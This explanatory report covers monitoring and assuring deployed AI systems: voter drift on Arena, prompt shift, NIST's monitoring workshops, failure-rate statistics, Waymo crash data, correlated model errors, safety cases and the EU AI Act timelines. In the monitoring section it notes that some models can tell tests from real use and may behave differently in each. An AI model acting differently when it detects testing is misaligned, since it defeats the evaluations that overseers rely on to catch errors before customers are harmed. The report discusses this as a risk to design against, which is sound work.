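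The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner, so people were rejecting more answers without changing their minds about which model was better. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who first voted in 2024 were harsher from the start than those who first voted in 2023.

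The rise persisted after adjustment for the language, type and difficulty of the questions, but the data did not include the questions themselves, so harder or different questions could still explain some of it. Arena's visitors are also not typical customers.

Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a rise in complaints as a measure of decline, though complaints shouldn't be ignored, since Anthropic's users were right in 2025 and 2026. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much stricter voters had become, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. An airline could do something similar by mixing last year's conversations with the new ones its staff grade. If the marks for the old conversations also fall, the staff have become stricter.

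### How an unchanged model ages

A model can also fall behind newer ones as its users' prompts change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) trained models on users' prompts from one period and tested them on prompts from later months. GPT-4o judged each older model's answers against those of a model trained on prompts from the test period. The more months separated the training and test prompts, the more the prompts differed and the more often the older model lost. Using a model with a different group of users or in a different part of the world had a similar effect.

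These losses measure what a company could gain by retraining. The older model's answers may have stayed as good as ever while the newer model's were better. The losses also depend on GPT-4o's judgment. Still, the result suggests that an airline should retest an unchanged agent on recent requests. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* says that performance inevitably declines after release, which is too strong a claim for an agent whose customers and rules stay much the same.

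### What makes monitoring hard in practice

The broadest account of these difficulties is the NIST report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 people at the largest, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring:

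| Category | What it checks | Example for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system still works as intended | Share of correct decisions |
| Operational | The service runs steadily | Timeouts in the booking database |
| Human factors | People understand the system and find its output good | Whether clerks still read the drafts |
| Security | The system resists attack and misuse | Messages written to trick it into paying |
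| Compliance | It follows laws and policies | Required identity checks |
| Large-scale impacts | Its wider effects on people are good | Whether some groups wait longer for refunds |

Workshop participants could easily name what to measure for functionality, but they lacked trusted methods for measuring it. They reported that drift was hard to detect, that too few cases had reliable right answers, and that tracking performance over long periods took effort. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, which may mean researchers have neglected them.

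Other barriers apply to every category. Records are scattered across the systems of several companies, and reading them can invade customers' privacy. Monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are scarce, and competition rewards companies for releasing products quickly and gives them little reason to share bad news. Automated requests for feedback don't supply the missing information, because most users ignore them and those who reply are mainly unhappy.

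Some models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each, so an agent could also pass every nightly test in a fixed suite and still make mistakes with customers. Grading how the agent handled ordinary requests reduces this risk, because nothing marks those requests as tests.

The report documents what practitioners find hard but does not test which monitoring methods work best. The participants left basic questions open, including how often to monitor and who should do it when one company builds the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it.

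## Combining the evidence to judge whether a system is safe enough

An airline that has tested its refund agent still has to decide whether to let it pay customers unsupervised. That decision depends on more than the agent's accuracy, because customers deal with a whole system that includes the booking database, the payment software, the clerks and any checks between the agent's decision and the payment.

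### From model errors to harm

Engineers start by listing the *hazards*, the ways the system could cause harm. They can go through the agent's steps and ask what would happen if each one were missing, wrong, late or repeated. Some hazards can occur without a model error. For example, if the bank's reply times out and the payment software tries again, the customer may get a correct refund twice.

For a hazard that does start with a model error, the engineers estimate

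harmful events = requests × rate of the error × share that the safeguards miss

Suppose the airline handles a million requests a year, with these results:

| Hazard | Model errors | Share missed | Harmful events | Loss per event | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a refund that is due | 40,000 | 50% | 20,000 | $200 | $4,000,000 |
| Pays too much | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | $100 | $200,000 |
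| Reveals another passenger's passport details | 500 | 10% | 50 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |

The agent pays too much 20 times as often as it reveals passport details, but the disclosures cost five times as much. The airline's total loss may still not include all the harm to passengers whose identities are stolen, so the airline needs a separate limit for each hazard. It could base each limit on how often its clerks make the same mistake, or choose a stricter one.

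Suppose it allows ten disclosures a year, or one per 100,000 requests. A filter on outgoing messages catches 90% of disclosures, so the agent itself can attempt at most one per 10,000 requests. It currently attempts one per 2,000. To meet the limit, the engineers can reduce the agent's attempts to a fifth of the current rate, or improve the filter until it misses 2% of disclosures instead of 10%.

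Tests can measure the agent's error rates, but only a trial with clerks can show how many errors the clerks let through. The engineers can't set a limit or design a test for a hazard that nobody has listed, so they should also read reports of failures elsewhere.

### How much a clean test proves

If an agent fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, testers set this probability to 5%:

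(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show that the agent attempts a disclosure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, they need about 30,000 trials without an attempt. Without the filter, the agent would have to meet the limit of 1 in 100,000 itself, and the testers would need about 300,000 such trials.

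A few failures don't make the requirement impossible to prove, but they make it more expensive:

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good enough, their real confidence is below 95%. An agent that meets the requirement can also fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

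The calculation applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose a new route brings in customers who write in Japanese, and the agent reveals someone's details in 1 in 1,000 of their requests. If these requests make up 10% of the total, they alone use up the allowance of 1 in 10,000.

A software update restarts the count, unless the engineers have good reason to think it doesn't affect the hazard. An airline with a million requests a year handles about 19,000 a week, so if it updates its agent weekly, no version will reach 30,000 real requests.

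Dependent trials can make a small test look large. Suppose the 30,000 trials are 300 requests repeated 100 times each. If the agent always fails the same requests, like the invented System A, the repeats add no information and the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If whoever marks the trials misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### The driving-distance argument

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used the same calculation to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

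Estimating a failure rate precisely, or showing an improvement, takes much longer:

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

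Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. They recommended adding simulation and other methods, running pilot studies, and writing regulations that could change as evidence came in. They also expected some uncertainty to remain.

Ten years later, fleets have driven enough miles to answer part of the question. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 271.3 million driverless miles, and Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With three such crashes, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is one per 35 million miles. The human rate is about one per five million, so chance can't explain the gap.

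The improvement was easier to detect because it was large. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a car with half the human failure rate needs only a tenth as many miles to show that it is safer as a car with a 20% lower rate. But the data came from carrying passengers on public roads, so they could not have informed the decision to start doing so.

Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing that Waymo's cars were no worse. Waymo also says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes. Its overall figure combines types of crash with different results. There were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind.

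The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion from fewer miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study used mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

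A crash record built up over many software releases can't show that the next one is safe. Waymo says it judges each release against acceptance criteria before deploying it, and uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

### Safeguards and shared failures

The airline's filter is one kind of safeguard. The agent could also *abstain* by passing a request to a clerk when it is unsure. A *fallback*, such as a simple program with fixed rules, could take over when the agent or one of its tools breaks down. A clerk or a second model could review each decision before the airline acts on it.

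Abstaining helps only if clerks make fewer errors than the agent would have made on the requests it hands over. Suppose the agent passes on 100,000 requests a year and would have got 30,000 of them wrong. If clerks get 20% wrong, the airline avoids 10,000 errors. If the requests are unusually hard and clerks get 35% wrong, the airline makes 5,000 more errors and has to pay the clerks as well. Having people review every decision has a different weakness, because they tend to approve a machine's wrong answers.

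Safeguards also fail together when they depend on the same thing. If the booking database goes down, the agent can't look up tickets, the second model can't check its work, and every request goes to the clerks at once. An airline that planned for 10% of requests to reach clerks won't have enough clerks.

Two checkers that each miss 5% of errors would together miss only 0.25% if their misses were independent (0.05 × 0.05). If they miss the same cases, the second adds nothing and the pair still misses 5%. In between, when each misses a share p and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

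p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

If the airline adds a second filter that also catches 90% of disclosures, it might expect only five of 500 attempted disclosures to get through. That assumes the two filters' misses are independent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 28 disclosures would get through. Even a correlation of 0.2 would let through 14, almost three times as many as independence would.

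#### How much language models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

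Buying from two suppliers may therefore protect less than it seems to. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

The 60% figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not the share of errors that a second model would miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates this rate from how often both models are wrong when at least one is. An airline that sends disagreements to a clerk needs both rates. Suppose two models each calculate the refund due, both are wrong on 2% of requests, and they reach the same wrong sum in 60% of those cases. Then 1.2% of requests pass the check with a wrong sum. If the models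 can only approve or deny, two wrong answers always match, so the full 2% pass.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) measures joint failure more directly. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed on 1.6%. If each had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed on about one question in 33,000. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the 1.6%, but the difference is far too large for chance. A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Fifteen independent models, each only 75% accurate, would have reached about 98% by voting.

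Errors in AI forecasts also overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If the models are equally accurate, averaging three forecasts with that correlation reduces the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Some overlap is unavoidable, because an unlikely event causes errors in every forecast at once.

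Shared errors can also distort the tests. Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others and found that it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. An airline that uses a language model to mark its 30,000 trials should have people mark a sample too, including trials that the model passed.

None of these studies measured how often two checkers miss the same errors in refund decisions, so the airline would have to measure this itself. It could plant several hundred known errors and count how many get past both checkers. Checkers of different kinds are probably less likely to miss the same errors. For example, a rule that blocks any message containing a passport number other than the customer's own doesn't depend on what a language model has learned.

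### Building a safety case

Engineers bring this evidence together in a safety case, which they commonly divide into claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds *defeaters*, possible facts that would make the evidence invalid or insufficient. The developer has to explain how it has addressed each defeater or why that defeater is not a concern.

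For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it reveals passport details in fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests from English-speaking customers. Part of the case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a disclosure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests | 30,000 clean trials | The trials repeated a few hundred requests |
| The filter catches at least 90% of disclosures | It caught 280 of 300 planted ones | The agent's own disclosures are harder to spot |
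| Staff will notice if either gets worse | The alarm went off in a rehearsal | An update changes the log format and the alarm receives no data |

The argument connecting the first two claims is that 1 in 10,000 multiplied by 1 in 10 gives 1 in 100,000. This holds only if the filter works as well on the agent's own disclosures as on the planted ones. A reviewer who doubts that it does can ask for evidence of how well the filter works on the agent's own disclosures.

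Waymo uses a safety case for its cars, with the stated goal of "absence of unreasonable risk". The company groups the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses claims and evidence before deployment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a published template for a different danger, that criminals might use an AI model for hacking. The template's main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two supporting claims are that the model would not make attackers more capable of conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

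This is an *inability* argument, which works only while the model is too weak to do the harm. For a more capable model, the developer would have to argue that its controls prevent the harm or that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

#### How confident can a safety case be?

Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the hacking case with seven parts, all of which had to be true, and calculated how certain each part must be for 95% confidence in the whole. The answer was 99.3%:

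0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Adding up the doubts gives almost the same result, since seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%. A full safety case has many more parts, and Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach for judgments about the future. In the refund case, if the airline is 95% sure of each of the three claims in the table and its doubts are independent, it is only about 86% sure of all three.

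Separate arguments for the same claim could help. Two arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong would both be wrong only 1% of the time, provided that they don't share an assumption. As with the two checkers, shared mistakes would reduce the benefit. Barrett and colleagues propose a method in which a panel of language models estimates the probabilities. The panel makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but its models may also share mistakes.

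Numerical estimates of confidence in an assurance case may not deserve much trust. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents had usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled test. Calculating confidence is probably more useful for finding the weakest part of a case than for deciding whether overall confidence is high enough.

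#### The danger of arguing for safety

The engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises the objections in her papers, which include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). One objection is *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. An engineer whose job is to show that the refund agent is safe may count 30,000 trials with no recorded failure without checking who marked them.

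The main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the review found that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident and criticised a "culture of paper safety". But Haddon-Cave also wrote that safety cases, done properly, are "about managing risk, not assuming safety".

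Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, agree that confirmation bias is a credible risk but reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning people inside and outside the company to find flaws in the case. This should help, though these people can only question evidence that the company lets them see. Writing down the limits and the defeaters before running the tests would be a stronger precaution, because nobody could then adjust them to fit the results.

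### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and consistent performance only from high-risk systems. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. According to Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, they have to collect and analyse performance data and use the findings to manage risk.

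As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary of July's amendments, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, for example in employment, education or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

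According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the first delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15 and the rules that define high-risk systems. The monitoring duty is in another chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it probably starts on the same dates. An airline's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but the airline must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026.

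The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Standards are meant to turn a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into procedures that a company can follow. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 already requires companies to document how they monitor AI, but a documented process can still miss a decline in performance. The NIST workshops found that trusted monitoring methods are still scarce, and Gauci wrote in March 2026 that European standards needed further work. A company preparing for 2027 therefore has to choose its own limits and tests and be ready to defend them.

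US rules for medical devices deal more directly with software updates. A manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, what results they must achieve, and what risks they could create.

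For example, the manufacturer of a tool that screens CT scans for osteoporosis could plan to retrain it for new scanner models. If the retrained tool passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without another application. A change outside the plan, such as using the tool on children, would normally need a new review. The manufacturer still has to collect new evidence for each update and commit to the pass mark before it knows the result.
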